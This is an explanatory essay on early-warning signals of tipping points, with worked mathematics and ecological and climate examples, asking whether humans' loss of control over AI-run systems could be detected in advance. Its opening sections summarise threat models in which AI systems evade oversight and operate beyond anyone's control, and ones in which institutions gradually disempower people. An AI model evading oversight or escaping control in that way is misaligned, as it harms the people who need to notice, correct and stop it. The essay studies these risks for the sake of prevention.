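# Early-warning signals of tipping points and the loss of human control over AI-run systems

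## Tipping points and the loss of human control

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small further change moves a system, through its own feedbacks, into a different lasting state. Some systems recover more and more slowly from small shocks as they near such a threshold. Researchers in ecology, climate science and finance measure that slowing and treat a trend in the measurements as an early-warning signal. The loss of human control over AI is a separate subject with a newer literature. Human control means people's ability to notice what AI-run systems do wrong, to stop or change it, and to make the change last. Some writers on AI expect that ability to decline gradually and then disappear permanently, much as a lake can change gradually before it reaches a tipping point. It is not known whether the two processes are similar enough to produce the same warning signals, and nobody seems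 to have published a measurement that would settle the question.

### A ball in a valley, and a lake

A system's condition, such as the clarity of the water in a lake, can be pictured as the position of a ball in a hilly landscape. The bottom of each valley is a stable state. A ball pushed a little way up the slope rolls back, at a speed called the recovery rate. A push strong enough to carry the ball over the ridge leaves it in another valley.

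The driver is whatever slowly changes the landscape. As the landscape changes, the valley grows shallower and the ridge sinks, until the valley floor and the ridge meet and the valley disappears. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation, and it is the standard form of a tipping point. The ball then rolls into the other valley with hardly any push. Someone who had watched only the ball would have seen little beforehand, because it lay near the bottom of its valley nearly the whole time. But the slope around it was becoming gentler, and a gentler slope returns the ball more slowly after a push. Early-warning signals are based on this slower return.

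Shallow lakes are the textbook case of a tipping point. The driver is the nutrient load, much of it from farms and sewage. In a clear lake, plants on the bottom compete with algae and hold the sediment in place, so a small bloom of algae fades. This is a stabilising (or negative) feedback, in which a change sets off effects that undo it. With enough nutrients, reinforcing (or positive) feedbacks take over. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) lists four. Murky water cuts off the light and kills the plants. Dead algae enrich the sediment, which becomes a source of nutrients inside the lake. Low oxygen releases phosphorus from the lake bed. Fish that eat other fish give way to fish that eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. Each of these changes helps the algae, and more algae strengthen each change, so the lake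 settles into a turbid state that is as stable as the clear one was.

To clear the lake, the town has to cut nutrients far below the level at which the lake turned cloudy, or dig out the sediment. In the picture, the first valley reappears while the second is still there, and the ball stays in the second until the driver has gone back far enough to remove it. This need to push the driver back well past the tipping point is called hysteresis.

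Abrams and colleagues wrote their synthesis because people were calling almost any fast change a "tipping point". They propose that a system has a tipping point in the strict sense only if it shows self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence.

The loop gain g measures the strength of feedback. It is the factor by which one trip round the feedback loop multiplies a small displacement Δx of the system, so that Δx(t+1) = g × Δx(t). A displacement shrinks to less than a tenth of its size in four rounds if g is 0.5, and in 22 rounds if g is 0.9. If g is above 1, the displacement grows by itself, as the squeal does when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker.

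A system with threshold behaviour responds only a little to a changing driver until the driver reaches a certain point, and then responds a great deal. The threshold is rarely a single number. The Amazon forest might survive the loss of half its trees under one combination of temperature, rainfall and fire, but collapse after losing a fifth under another. Abrams and colleagues therefore prefer to think of the threshold as a surface running through all the conditions that matter. Anyone who watches only one driver can badly misjudge how close the system is to it.

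Persistence means that the system does not return to its earlier state on its own when the driver returns to its earlier level. Some changes are harder to reverse than others. Nobody can rebuild an ice sheet on a human timescale, but a town can restore a lake at some expense, and the users of a messaging platform can leave it if they manage to coordinate.

Under these criteria, Abrams and colleagues do not count smartphone adoption as a tipping point, because it had network feedbacks and lock-in but no sharp threshold. Ecologists use a looser term, regime shift, for any large, abrupt and persistent change in how a system works, whatever the cause.

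Abrams and colleagues are least confident about social systems, whose thresholds they rate as the weakest of any they compare, because people can see a threshold coming and move it. They still list "democratic collapse" among their examples and say it has all three properties: institutions that weaken each other, rapid change of regime, and no recovery without rebuilding. Of their examples, this is the closest to a loss of human control, but it is a judgement in a conceptual paper, with no measured gain or threshold to support it.

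### Two things called loss of control

Definitions of loss of control over AI differ a good deal, and much of the confusion comes from one phrase covering two situations.

In one sense of "loss of control", an operator can no longer stop a particular AI system. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, uses the term this way. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the report's scenario as one in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, and regaining control may be very costly or impossible. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans among the capabilities that could bring this about.

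In the other situation, the institutions that run on AI systems stop responding to people in general, even though every machine may still obey its owner. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI catastrophes by their causal features, classes this gradual kind as multi-agent and non-linear, meaning that no single system or event causes it. Stopping it would require switching off thousands of systems, each of which somebody depends on.

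*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for taking the second situation seriously. It argues that economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests tolerably well, partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed people in order to function. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, and needs them as clerks and soldiers, has a reason to keep them reasonably content, regardless of its constitution. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment, and they think people underrate it because no society has ever been without it.

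Kulveit and colleagues argue that when AI does people's work more cheaply, people lose the influence they had because their labour was needed, and they also have less to bargain with when they vote or protest. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI would pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do. Companies that earn money without workers can also spend some of it on shaping laws that make it easier to do without workers. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which the human share of influence shrinks though people may keep getting richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure even what they need to live. They consider the extreme form of this an existential catastrophe, which could happen without anyone seizing power.

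This argument is based on incentives, and it depends mostly on the claim that institutions serve people largely because they need them. If law, habit and voting can keep institutions serving human interests without that need, the decline would be slower or might stop. Kulveit and colleagues treat the location of the tipping points as an open question and call for indicators that would give early warning.

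In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) makes a related distinction between two hypotheses. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, which she takes to be the conventional one, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a misaligned superintelligence. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She illustrates this with an imagined scenario set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, economic upheaval and the erosion of rights have each done damage that looked survivable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents, markets crash, and governments that no longer trust each other or their own information cannot organise a response.

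Kasirzadeh describes a ball in a valley that grows shallower for years, until a push that would once have been harmless dislodges it. This is close to the picture ecologists use. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that requires neither a push nor a crash. Institutions may run smoothly throughout, and better than before by many measures, while people matter less and less in them. Which account is right matters because a system about to collapse and a system quietly changing whom it benefits may produce different warning signals, or none at all.

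Kasirzadeh notes in a footnote that it is an open question how to identify early-warning signals that a system is nearing the point where "negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process". Elsewhere she answers the objection that her hypothesis is too complex to be useful by saying that monitoring could track critical thresholds and detect early-warning signals, though it would need a lot of development. Her reply therefore depends on a method that, according to her footnote, nobody has yet. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it leaves the objection unanswered for now.

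Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues model only the feedback loops that make things worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies reinterpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The criticism is a little too strong against Kasirzadeh, whose footnote is about the failure of such counteracting loops, but it fits her 2040 scenario well enough. In the landscape picture, public resistance is part of what makes the valley steep, so we can't tell from an account that omits it how deep the valley is today or how near the edge is. Jedlička's own evidence is historical analogy, which he calls mainly heuristic. It shows that resistance is likely, but not that it would be enough.

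### The point of no return

The essay *Disempowerment spirals* offers an explanation for why people might not simply stop a process once it had become bad enough. A disempowerment spiral is a feedback loop in which a threat reduces the capacity to respond to that same threat. The essay's example is a city that falls to organised crime. The gang frightens witnesses, bribes officers and acquires a reputation that keeps everybody else quiet. Each step makes the next one easier, and the gang takes over without ever overpowering the police in open battle.

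The essay divides the capacity to respond into reasoning (noticing the problem and working out what would help), implementation (doing it) and, for groups, coordination. These categories apply fairly directly to an organisation run by AI. Suppose an insurer hands its claims decisions to a set of AI agents. After some years, managers learn about errors only through reports written by other agents, the staff who could settle claims by hand have left, and no department can change its own part without breaking the others'. In this hypothetical case, the insurer could lose its capacity to respond even if the agents always followed their instructions.

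Such a spiral has a point of no return, the last moment when people could still restore control with the measures available to them. The essay places it where people still hold considerable power, but less than the growing amount they need to contain the problem. This is typically well before they are at their weakest. A country at war passes it when it has lost too much industry to make weapons, though its army may stay in the field long afterwards. A firm passes it when too many of the people who could have repaired its culture have resigned, though its quarterly figures can still look fine. The insurer's managers would also see nothing unusual until they tried to reverse a decision and couldn't, because an unused power looks the same whether or not it still works. The essay acknowledges that it has no tight argument that existential risks in general follow this pattern, but it offers a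 collection of cases in which the pattern is easy to recognise.

A point of no return differs from a tipping point, though the two are easy to confuse and the essay calls the former a "critical threshold". A point of no return depends on what people can do and how long they take to do it, as well as on the system and its driver, which alone determine the tipping point. It can come before or after the tipping point.

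A hypothetical lake turns turbid when its nutrient load exceeds 100 units. The load is now 80 and rises by 4 a year, so it will reach the threshold in five years. The town needs eight years to plan, finance and build a treatment plant. If the lake turns turbid as soon as it crosses the threshold, the town needed to start three years ago. The town has therefore passed its point of no return, although the water is still clear and the tipping point is five years away.

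Lakes and many other systems do not turn in a moment, however. Abrams and colleagues note that a system which changes slowly compared with its driver can overshoot a tipping point briefly without any lasting shift. If this lake can spend six years above the threshold before the algae take hold for good, a plant that opens in year eight, and cuts the load at once and far enough, arrives in time. The town then has three years left in which to decide. Put generally:

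latest useful start = time of crossing + time the system can spend beyond the threshold − time the response takes

Even a complete shift may be reversible. Engineers can restart a collapsed power grid, and a town with enough money can dredge its lake. Conversely, people can pass a point of no return without a tipping point if their skill and authority decline smoothly until they can no longer recover control. It is harder to determine whether human control over AI has a tipping point than whether people could lose that control for good.

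In the lake example, the town needs eight years to respond no matter how murky the water becomes. In a disempowerment spiral, the response time grows because the process reduces people's capacity to respond. In the first year, the insurer could perhaps return to human claims handlers within a month, while they are still on the payroll. By the fifth year it would have to recruit and train them, and by the tenth there might be nobody left who could teach the work. A year's warning would therefore be ample in the first year but too short to help by the tenth.

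## How the signals arise and how they are computed

When a valley grows shallower, the change shows up in ordinary measurements. Physicists first described this effect, called critical slowing down, in magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. Wissel brought it into ecology in 1984, but little came of it for about twenty years. In 2009, Scheffer and colleagues published a review that presented early-warning signals as a generic tool for very different systems. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, found studies of real data in ecology and climate from 2007 onwards, but in health, the social sciences and the physical sciences only after the 2009 review. Across 229 studies they counted 65 different signals, 44 of which appeared only once. The most common were variance and autocorrelation,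 which can both be derived from one short equation.

### Slowing down near a fold

The simplest equation with a fold bifurcation is

dx/dt = m − x²

Here x is the state of the system and m is the driver, measured as the distance left to the tipping point. When m is positive, the system has two equilibria, a stable one at √m (the valley floor) and an unstable one at −√m (the ridge). They merge when m reaches zero, and when m is negative there is no equilibrium.

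To find the recovery rate, put the system a little way off the valley floor, at x = √m + y. The equation then becomes

dy/dt = −2√m · y − y²

When y is small, y² is much smaller and can be ignored. The displacement then shrinks in proportion to its own size, at the recovery rate k = 2√m, so a fraction exp(−kt) of it is left after a time t. At m = 1 the recovery rate is 2, and the displacement loses 86% of its size in one unit of time. At m = 0.01 the rate is 0.2, and the displacement loses only 18% in the same time. At m = 0 the rate is zero.

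Timing the recovery from a shock is the most direct test, but it requires a clean shock and a clear idea of where the system normally rests, and outside a laboratory people often have neither. Most methods use the small random disturbances that every system undergoes all the time. Adding them to the equation gives

dy = −k y dt + s dW

where dW stands for white noise, a stream of shocks each independent of the last, and s is their strength. In each unit of time the shocks add s² to the variance of y, while recovery removes 2k times whatever variance there is. The two balance at

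variance = s² / (2k)

Now suppose somebody measures the system at regular intervals dt. Of any displacement at one measurement, a fraction exp(−k dt) survives to the next, and the rest of the new value is fresh noise. The correlation between neighbouring measurements is therefore

lag-1 autocorrelation = exp(−k dt)

With dt = 0.5, the numbers are as follows.

| Driver m | Recovery rate k | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance |
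|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.25 s² |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.5 s² |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 2.5 s² |

Both signals rise late. By m = 0.25, the driver has gone three quarters of the way from m = 1 to the tipping point, but the recovery rate has only halved. The strength of the shocks, s, affects the variance but not the autocorrelation, so rougher weather would raise a lake's variance even if its recovery rate hadn't changed. Analysts therefore trust a rise in both signals more than a rise in variance alone.

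In principle, one can estimate the date of a tipping point by extrapolating the recovery rate to zero. The recovery rate comes from the autocorrelation, k = −ln(autocorrelation)/dt. For a fold, k² equals 4m, so k² falls in a straight line if the driver moves steadily. If k falls from 2 to 1 over the first 75 years of a record, k² falls from 4 to 1, and the line reaches zero in year 100. But a system can also lose stability through a Hopf bifurcation, in which a steady state gives way to oscillation. In that case k itself falls in a straight line, as *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) explains, and the same two measurements give year 150. Estimating the date therefore requires knowing which kind of bifurcation the system is approaching.

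Du Plessis and colleagues also list the assumptions behind the derivation. The driver must move the system slowly, and in a consistent direction, through a bifurcation. The noise must be simple and weak, the data plentiful, and the system close enough to the bifurcation for the simple equation to apply. They add that researchers don't always state these assumptions and that it is often unclear how to check them.

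The formulas work well as the system approaches the fold but become inaccurate close to it, where the assumption of weak noise breaks down even in the worked example. When s = 0.1 and m = 1, the fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the ridge is 2 units from the valley floor. At m = 0.01, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.16, and the ridge is 0.2 away. The y² term we dropped is then nearly as large as the term we kept, and shocks of that size would very probably have pushed the system over the ridge already.

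### Skewness and flickering

Restoring the y² term makes the side of the valley facing the ridge gentler than the other. At m = 0.25, a system 0.4 above its resting value starts back at a speed of 0.56, while one 0.4 below it, on the ridge side, starts back at 0.24. The system therefore spends longer on the ridge side, and a histogram of its values develops a tail in that direction. Skewness, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation, measures this asymmetry. It can rise or fall before a transition, depending on whether the alternative state lies above or below the present one. Because it comes from the y² term, it stays close to zero unless the noise is strong enough to carry the system well up the side of the valley.

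Flickering requires even stronger noise and a second valley to fall into. The equation m − x² has no second valley, because x falls without limit once it passes the ridge. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) uses a model that has one. In it, a stock of vegetation grows, animals graze it, and it collapses through a fold once the grazing rate passes about 2.6. In one simulation, the grazing rate rose over 10,000 time steps under strong noise. From about step 2,000, the stock kept dropping into the overgrazed state and recovering, and its stays there grew longer.

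The usual signals behaved oddly in this run. Autocorrelation was close to 1 nearly throughout and rose only slightly. The standard deviation rose until about step 8,000, then fell over the last fifth of the record because the stock was by then overgrazed most of the time and returned to its old state only occasionally. Dakos and colleagues concede in the 2012 paper that flickering is not, strictly speaking, an early warning, since the system has already changed state many times. It does reveal that a second state exists. One technique for finding that state, potential analysis, uses how often the system takes each value to reconstruct the landscape, then counts the valleys.

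### One snapshot of many places

Long records are often missing, but an analyst can compute the statistics across many similar units side by side, such as patches of vegetation, in a single snapshot instead of over time. Patches that recover slowly stray further from their resting state, which raises the variance across the landscape. The effects of neighbouring patches on them also last longer, so patches near each other become more alike.

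This works best when the units are alike. In Masuda (2026), *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, the variance across the nodes of a network splits exactly into two parts. One part comes from differences between the nodes' resting levels, which exist even far from any transition, as between a busy airport and a quiet one. The other comes from fluctuations around those levels, and only this part can grow without limit near the tipping point. The first part is zero on a uniform grid, but on an irregular network it can hide the second, and it may itself rise or fall as the driver changes. The second part grows only if the noise excites the pattern of movement that is slowing down and that pattern differs from node to node. When all the nodes rise and fall together, the variance across them does not change.

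In Masuda's simulations on five networks, from a square grid to the United States power grid, the same statistic on the same network could move in opposite directions depending on which driver pushed the system towards tipping. Measuring each node against its own baseline, recorded far from the transition, fixes this problem for the variance but helps much less with skewness or Moran's I, a measure of how alike connected nodes are. Both settle at values that depend on the network, and nobody can say in general which way they should move.

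Watching every node may also be impractical. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, simulated networks of 43 to 217 oscillators that synchronize once the coupling between them is strong enough. On two measures of success, warnings from three to five well-chosen "sentinel" nodes were nearly as good as warnings from all the nodes. But the best sentinels were the nodes that stood out when the coupling had reached 90% of its critical value. Finding them required observing the whole network at that point, and a real observer wouldn't know when that was.

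### From a record to a trend

In their 2012 guide, Dakos and colleagues turn the theory into a procedure and test it on a second simulation of the grazing model. The simulation had weak noise and ran for 1,000 steps, with the collapse at about step 970. It is a useful example because it is known to contain a fold.

An analyst first chooses a variable to measure. In a system with many variables, only one combination of them slows down near a fold, and measuring that combination would give the clearest signal. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that this combination is rarely observable, and that other fluctuations in the system can hide the signal in whatever the analyst measures instead. The analyst also needs measurements at regular intervals. Filling gaps by interpolation is risky because interpolated values lie between their neighbours and make the series look smoother than it was.

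The sampling interval matters as much as the choice of variable. In the worked example, with dt = 5 instead of 0.5, the autocorrelation is below 0.01 at both m = 1 and m = 0.25, and only 0.37 at m = 0.01. Someone sampling at that interval would see almost no rise in autocorrelation until the system was close to tipping. Dakos and colleagues recommend intervals shorter than the system's recovery time. They also note that many monitoring programmes space their samples to avoid autocorrelation, which is sensible for most statistics but discards the information needed here.

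The next step is to remove trends and seasonal cycles, which can raise autocorrelation whatever the recovery rate. In a steadily climbing series, for example, low values sit next to low values and high next to high. The usual method is to fit a smooth curve to the record and keep only the deviations from it. The smoother's width, or bandwidth, determines how closely the curve follows the data. If it is too wide, part of the trend remains, and if it is too narrow, the fluctuations are removed along with the trend. Taking the difference between successive values also removes a trend, but it distorts what is left. For a series like the one in the worked example, differencing changes an autocorrelation of 0.9 to −0.05.

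The analyst then slides a window along the deviations and computes the autocorrelation, variance and skewness inside it at each position. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, advise at least 30 to 50 observations per window and mention half the length of the record as a common starting point. Dakos and colleagues used half, or 485 of their 970 points. This gives hundreds of estimates, but they contain much less independent information than their number suggests, because neighbouring windows share nearly all their data. Only the first and last windows share no data, so the resulting curve is largely a smooth comparison of the two halves of the record.

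A long window also weakens the signal. Suppose m falls steadily from 1 to 0 over a century, with a measurement every half year. If the formulas held to the end, the true autocorrelation would finish close to 1. But a window covering the last half of the record would give about 0.72, because it averages in decades when the system was still fairly stable. A window covering the last quarter would give 0.79, and one covering the last tenth 0.86. Shorter windows, however, give noisier estimates. By a standard approximation, the sampling error of an autocorrelation near 0.6 is 0.08 for a window of 100 measurements and 0.18 for a window of 20. The second figure is three quarters of the whole rise from 0.37 to 0.61.

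To put a number on the trend, most researchers use Kendall's tau (τ). They take every possible pair of window estimates and count a pair as concordant if the later value is higher, and discordant if it is lower. Then

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

with a small correction for ties. It runs from −1 for a steady fall to +1 for a steady rise. The estimates 0.40, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.60 form six pairs, of which five are concordant and one is discordant, so τ is 4/6, or 0.67. Because τ uses only the order of the values, it carries no information about the size of the rise. A climb from 0.400 to 0.402 can score a perfect 1, just as a climb from 0.4 to 0.9 can.

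τ also does not distinguish a steady rise from the accelerating one that theory predicts near a transition. Kato and Masuda address this by adding a tool called TIPMOC, which fits the signal with a straight line and with a curve that rises towards infinity at some value of the driver. It flags a transition only when the curve fits much better than the line for three windows in a row.

In the simulated grazing data, autocorrelation rose almost in a straight line (τ = 0.94 after detrending), and the standard deviation also rose. Skewness fell, but irregularly (τ = −0.48). A fall is expected when the alternative state lies below the current one.

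Dakos and colleagues then repeated the calculation with windows from 25% to 75% of the record and bandwidths from 5 to 200 steps. Autocorrelation rose in every case, but the trend in standard deviation turned negative for some of the narrowest bandwidths, probably because detrending had removed most of the variability. The choice of bandwidth, made before any signal had appeared, could therefore reverse the trend in standard deviation.

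A further test on the same data used no windows. It used models in which each value depends on earlier values and the strength of that dependence may drift over time. The model going back one step showed clear slowing down (τ = 0.74), while the model going back three steps showed weak slowing down (τ = 0.16). The two fitted almost equally well by the usual criterion for comparing models.

An analyst who tries enough settings will usually find one that produces a rising signal. Dakos and colleagues therefore ask for results across the whole range of settings. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes ask for the same, and complain that many studies report results for only one setting.

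### Comparison with surrogate data

Even a τ of 0.9 may be weak evidence of an approaching transition. A series with no transition ahead also fluctuates, and overlapping windows turn those fluctuations into long, smooth rises and falls. The ordinary significance test for τ assumes independent values, so it greatly overstates the significance of these chance trends.

To test whether a trend could have arisen by chance, researchers can generate artificial series that resemble the original but have no approaching tipping point, then count how many show a trend at least as strong. Dakos and colleagues fitted a standard linear model with constant properties to their detrended data, generated 1,000 series from it, and analysed each using the same windows. At most one in a thousand matched the original trend in autocorrelation, compared with 7.3% for standard deviation and 80% for skewness. Only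 autocorrelation passed the usual 5% threshold at the settings they chose, even though the data were built to contain a fold and had about a thousand evenly spaced points.

Other ways of making surrogates preserve different properties of the record. Phase randomisation splits the record into waves of different frequencies, preserves the strength of each, and shifts them at random against one another. The resulting surrogate has the same average autocorrelation as the original, but its autocorrelation doesn't change systematically over time. Block bootstrapping cuts the record into stretches and draws from them at random, which preserves the patterns within each stretch. Du Plessis and colleagues stress that the choice of method isn't trivial, citing an argument by Ben-Yami and others that phase randomisation can be the wrong comparison when the record has gaps, or when a simple model with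 a two-step memory describes the system better.

A trend that passes this test is unlikely to be a chance fluctuation in a stable linear system, so something about the system has probably changed. The test can't show that the change is an approaching fold, because it compares the data only with systems whose properties stay constant.

### Learning the signals from simulations

The procedure described so far reduces each window to one or two numbers. A neural network can work on the record itself and pick up patterns that those numbers miss. Bury, Sujith and colleagues introduced such classifiers in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021). There are far too few real examples of tipping to train on, so researchers simulate large numbers of series, some heading for a tipping point and some not, and train the network to tell them apart. Close to a bifurcation, very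 different systems behave like one of a few standard equations, such as m − x², so a network that has learned these might recognise the same behaviour in a system it has never seen.

According to Du Plessis and colleagues, classifiers of this kind catch more real transitions than autocorrelation and variance do, raise fewer false alarms, and can give longer warning. But these advantages hold mainly on data that resemble the classifiers' training data. On other data they remain prone to false alarms, and their performance depends heavily on whether the simulated series without a tipping point are realistic enough. Their output is also hard to interpret. Some networks give a transition a probability of 1 well before it happens, and it isn't clear what that means when people could still change the driver.

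To make the output more useful, some later work has the network estimate how far the driver is from the tipping point, or how much time remains. With in-context learning, networks trained only on bifurcations recognised other kinds of tipping with what Du Plessis and colleagues call reasonable skill. *Echoes Before Collapse* (2025) applies deep learning to flickering. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) instead uses a single classical statistic.

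*Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) combines learning with theory. Its method describes a nonlinear system through many functions of its state, chosen so that a linear rule can predict how they change over time. It then measures how poorly a small number of linear patterns accounts for the next step. This error grows near a bifurcation, as more slow patterns appear and fluctuations get larger. The paper extends the method to rate-induced tipping by adding the history of the driver. In this type of tipping, the driver changes too fast for the system to follow, and the recovery rate does not have to reach zero.

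In their simulations of such cases, autocorrelation and variance rose whether or not the system went on to tip, while the new measure rose much more in the runs that tipped. Functions learned by a neural network worked better than functions fixed in advance. But the method needs a record of the right driver, and under the theory, the error can also grow for reasons other than a system falling behind. The most realistic test used ten runs of a global climate model, with the flow of sea ice through the Denmark Strait as the driver. The measure separated the runs in which the Atlantic overturning circulation weakened sharply from those in which it stayed strong, but the circulation weakened sharply in only two runs, too few to tell how often the measure would miss such a weakening.

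## When the signals fail

Some systems tip without slowing down beforehand, so flat autocorrelation doesn't show that a system is safe. Slowing down can also occur without leading to an abrupt change, so even a statistically significant rise in autocorrelation doesn't show that a system is about to tip. Researchers in the field accept most of this, but they disagree more about how useful the signals remain.

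### Shocks, speed and sudden steps

The theory assumes that a driver slowly flattens the valley while small shocks jostle the ball. But a large enough shock can throw the ball out of a valley that hasn't flattened. Global Tipping Points (2023) gives the example of a drought that pushes the Amazon rainforest past the point where it can recover. In such a case, the forest's recovery rate doesn't change before the drought, so there is no slowing down to detect.

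In practice, shocks and bifurcations often work together, since a smaller shock is enough to empty a shallower valley. Sanders, Kuehn and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning of critical transitions*, give a standard approximation for how strong this effect is in a simple model with a ridge on either side of the valley. The average wait until random shocks carry the system over a ridge is roughly

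wait = π / (√2 · k) × exp(k²/2)

where k is the recovery rate, in units that fix the strength of the noise. At k = 6 the wait is about 24 million units of time, and at k = 4 it is about 1,700. The recovery rate has fallen by a third, while the wait has shrunk by a factor of nearly 15,000. So slowing down can be a good sign of danger even when a shock does the tipping, provided that the valley was growing shallower first.

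Rate-driven tipping requires neither a large shock nor a shallower valley. Take the fold equation dx/dt = m − x² and let the whole landscape slide sideways at speed r without changing shape. If c is the landscape's position, the equation becomes dx/dt = m − (x − c)². Writing y = x − c for the ball's position within the moving landscape gives

dy/dt = (m − r) − y²

This is the fold equation again, with m − r in place of m. Suppose m = 1. Stopping the landscape at any position would give a recovery rate of 2 and reveal no fold. But once r exceeds 1, the ball has nowhere to rest, so it falls behind the moving valley and drops over the ridge.

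Whether the record contains a warning depends on how the driver speeds up. At r = 0.75, the ball trails some way behind the valley floor and recovers at a rate of 1 instead of 2, so recovery does slow if the driver accelerates gradually. This fits the 2024 review by Dakos and colleagues, which remarks that rate-driven tipping could also show early warnings. If r jumps from 0.1 to 1.5, however, the record before the jump contains almost no warning. That could matter for AI, where the driver may move quickly.

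The signals can also fail when the driver changes suddenly. Suppose a lake turns turbid at a nutrient load of 100. The load has been 80 for years, but then a sewage works fails and it rises to 120 within a month. Every measurement taken before the failure reflects a load of 80, so it gives no warning of the jump. *Spatial early warning signals for impending regime shifts* notes that extreme droughts can likewise cause shifts that no spatial signal predicts, because the signals need a driver that changes slowly.

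### Silent catastrophes

Even when a system approaches a fold slowly, with only small shocks, someone measuring the wrong variable may miss the slowing down. A system with several variables slows down in only one direction. Suppose one variable recovers at a rate k that is falling towards zero, while a second, independent variable always recovers at a rate of 5. The variance of the second stays at s²/10 however close the first is to tipping.

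*Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) bases its finding on a published model of a predator and its prey. The model counts young and adult prey separately, and the predator eats only adults. As the predator's death rate rises, its population shrinks and then collapses at a fold bifurcation, where the death rate is about 0.553. Boerlijst and colleagues raised the predator's death rate from 0.4 in steps of 0.001, ran the model for 60,000 time units at each step, and added random variation to the death rates in four ways.

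When the variation affected only the young prey, or all three groups independently, variability and autocorrelation rose only in the young prey. When it affected only the adult prey, or all three groups in unison, neither indicator gave a warning in any group, and autocorrelation fell in all of them. The predator, the species about to collapse, showed no signal in any of the four cases.

The reason is that near this fold the slow direction lies almost entirely along the number of young prey. Shocks to the adults push the system in other directions, in which recovery gets faster as the collapse approaches. The case in which all groups vary in unison is worrying because bad weather may well affect a whole food web at once. Boerlijst and colleagues add that monitoring of fish stocks often covers only older fish, so people could miss the signal even where it exists.

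They found silent collapses in three examples, including a much more detailed model of animals that grow in size, and concluded that the phenomenon isn't extremely rare, though they don't know how common it is in real ecosystems. As they acknowledge, this doesn't contradict the theory of the fold, since the system does slow down. Somebody who could disturb the young prey directly would see the slow recovery, but monitoring whichever variable is convenient may not reveal it.

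Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) describe a milder version in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*. In their two-variable model, the direction that leads to the fold is not the slowest one at first. An analyst who tracks the slowest direction sees hardly any trend until shortly before the tipping point, when the direction that leads to the fold becomes the slowest.

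Hastings and Wysham challenged the idea of general warning signals in 2010. UC Davis' *Climate 'Tipping Points' May Arrive Without Warning, Says Top Forecaster* quotes Hastings as saying that "regime shifts with potentially large consequences can happen without warning". The ball-in-a-valley picture assumes a resting point, which a chaotically fluctuating system doesn't have. Boerlijst and colleagues cite work showing that the signals can also be absent before transitions in such systems.

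### When one system tips another

A system's driver may itself be a system that can tip. Ashwin and colleagues studied pairs in which a slow "upstream" system drives a "downstream" system that reacts about twenty times faster, to find out how much warning the downstream system's fluctuations provide.

Ashwin and colleagues scored the warnings by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen run that tips as more dangerous than a randomly chosen run that doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. They simulated 1,000 runs with varying strengths of coupling. For each prediction time and time horizon, they compared 100 runs that tipped within the horizon with 100 that didn't.

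In one version, the force on the downstream system grew steadily with the state of the upstream one. The downstream system tipped after the upstream one, and its fluctuations gave some useful warning, though less than the upstream system's. In the other version, the force was strong only while the upstream system was moving between its two states. The downstream system then tipped in the middle of the upstream transition, and its earlier record predicted this no better than a random guess. The force on it had barely changed until the upstream system began to tip, so its recovery rate had nothing to respond to.

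A possible real-world example is the Greenland ice sheet and the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Melting ice adds fresh water to the North Atlantic, which can weaken the circulation, and the flow of fresh water peaks while the ice sheet is collapsing. Suppose, for illustration, that warming takes 300 years to bring an ice sheet to its tipping point and the ice sheet then takes 50 years to collapse. Measurements of the ocean alone could give at most 50 years of warning, although the process had already been under way for 300 years when the collapse began.

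One response is to watch the upstream system as well, which Ashwin and colleagues found could give a skilful warning of its own tipping. This requires knowing which systems are connected and how, and *Coupled catastrophes* shows that this may not be obvious. In its model of three systems in a row, the first can tip and nudge the second just enough to tip the third, without the second tipping itself. Someone watching the second system for a transition would not see one.

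### Slowing down before a smooth change

False warnings are harder to dismiss as bad luck, because some have the same mathematical cause as true ones. Consider

du/dt = μu − u³

where u is the distance from a resting state and μ is the driver. While μ is negative, the resting state is stable and its recovery rate is −μ, which falls to zero as μ rises to zero. Autocorrelation and variance rise just as they do near a fold. But when μ passes zero, the system only drifts to a new stable state at a distance of √μ. At μ = 0.01 it has moved by 0.1, and if μ goes back below zero, it returns. There is no jump and no hysteresis. Mathematicians call this a supercritical bifurcation.

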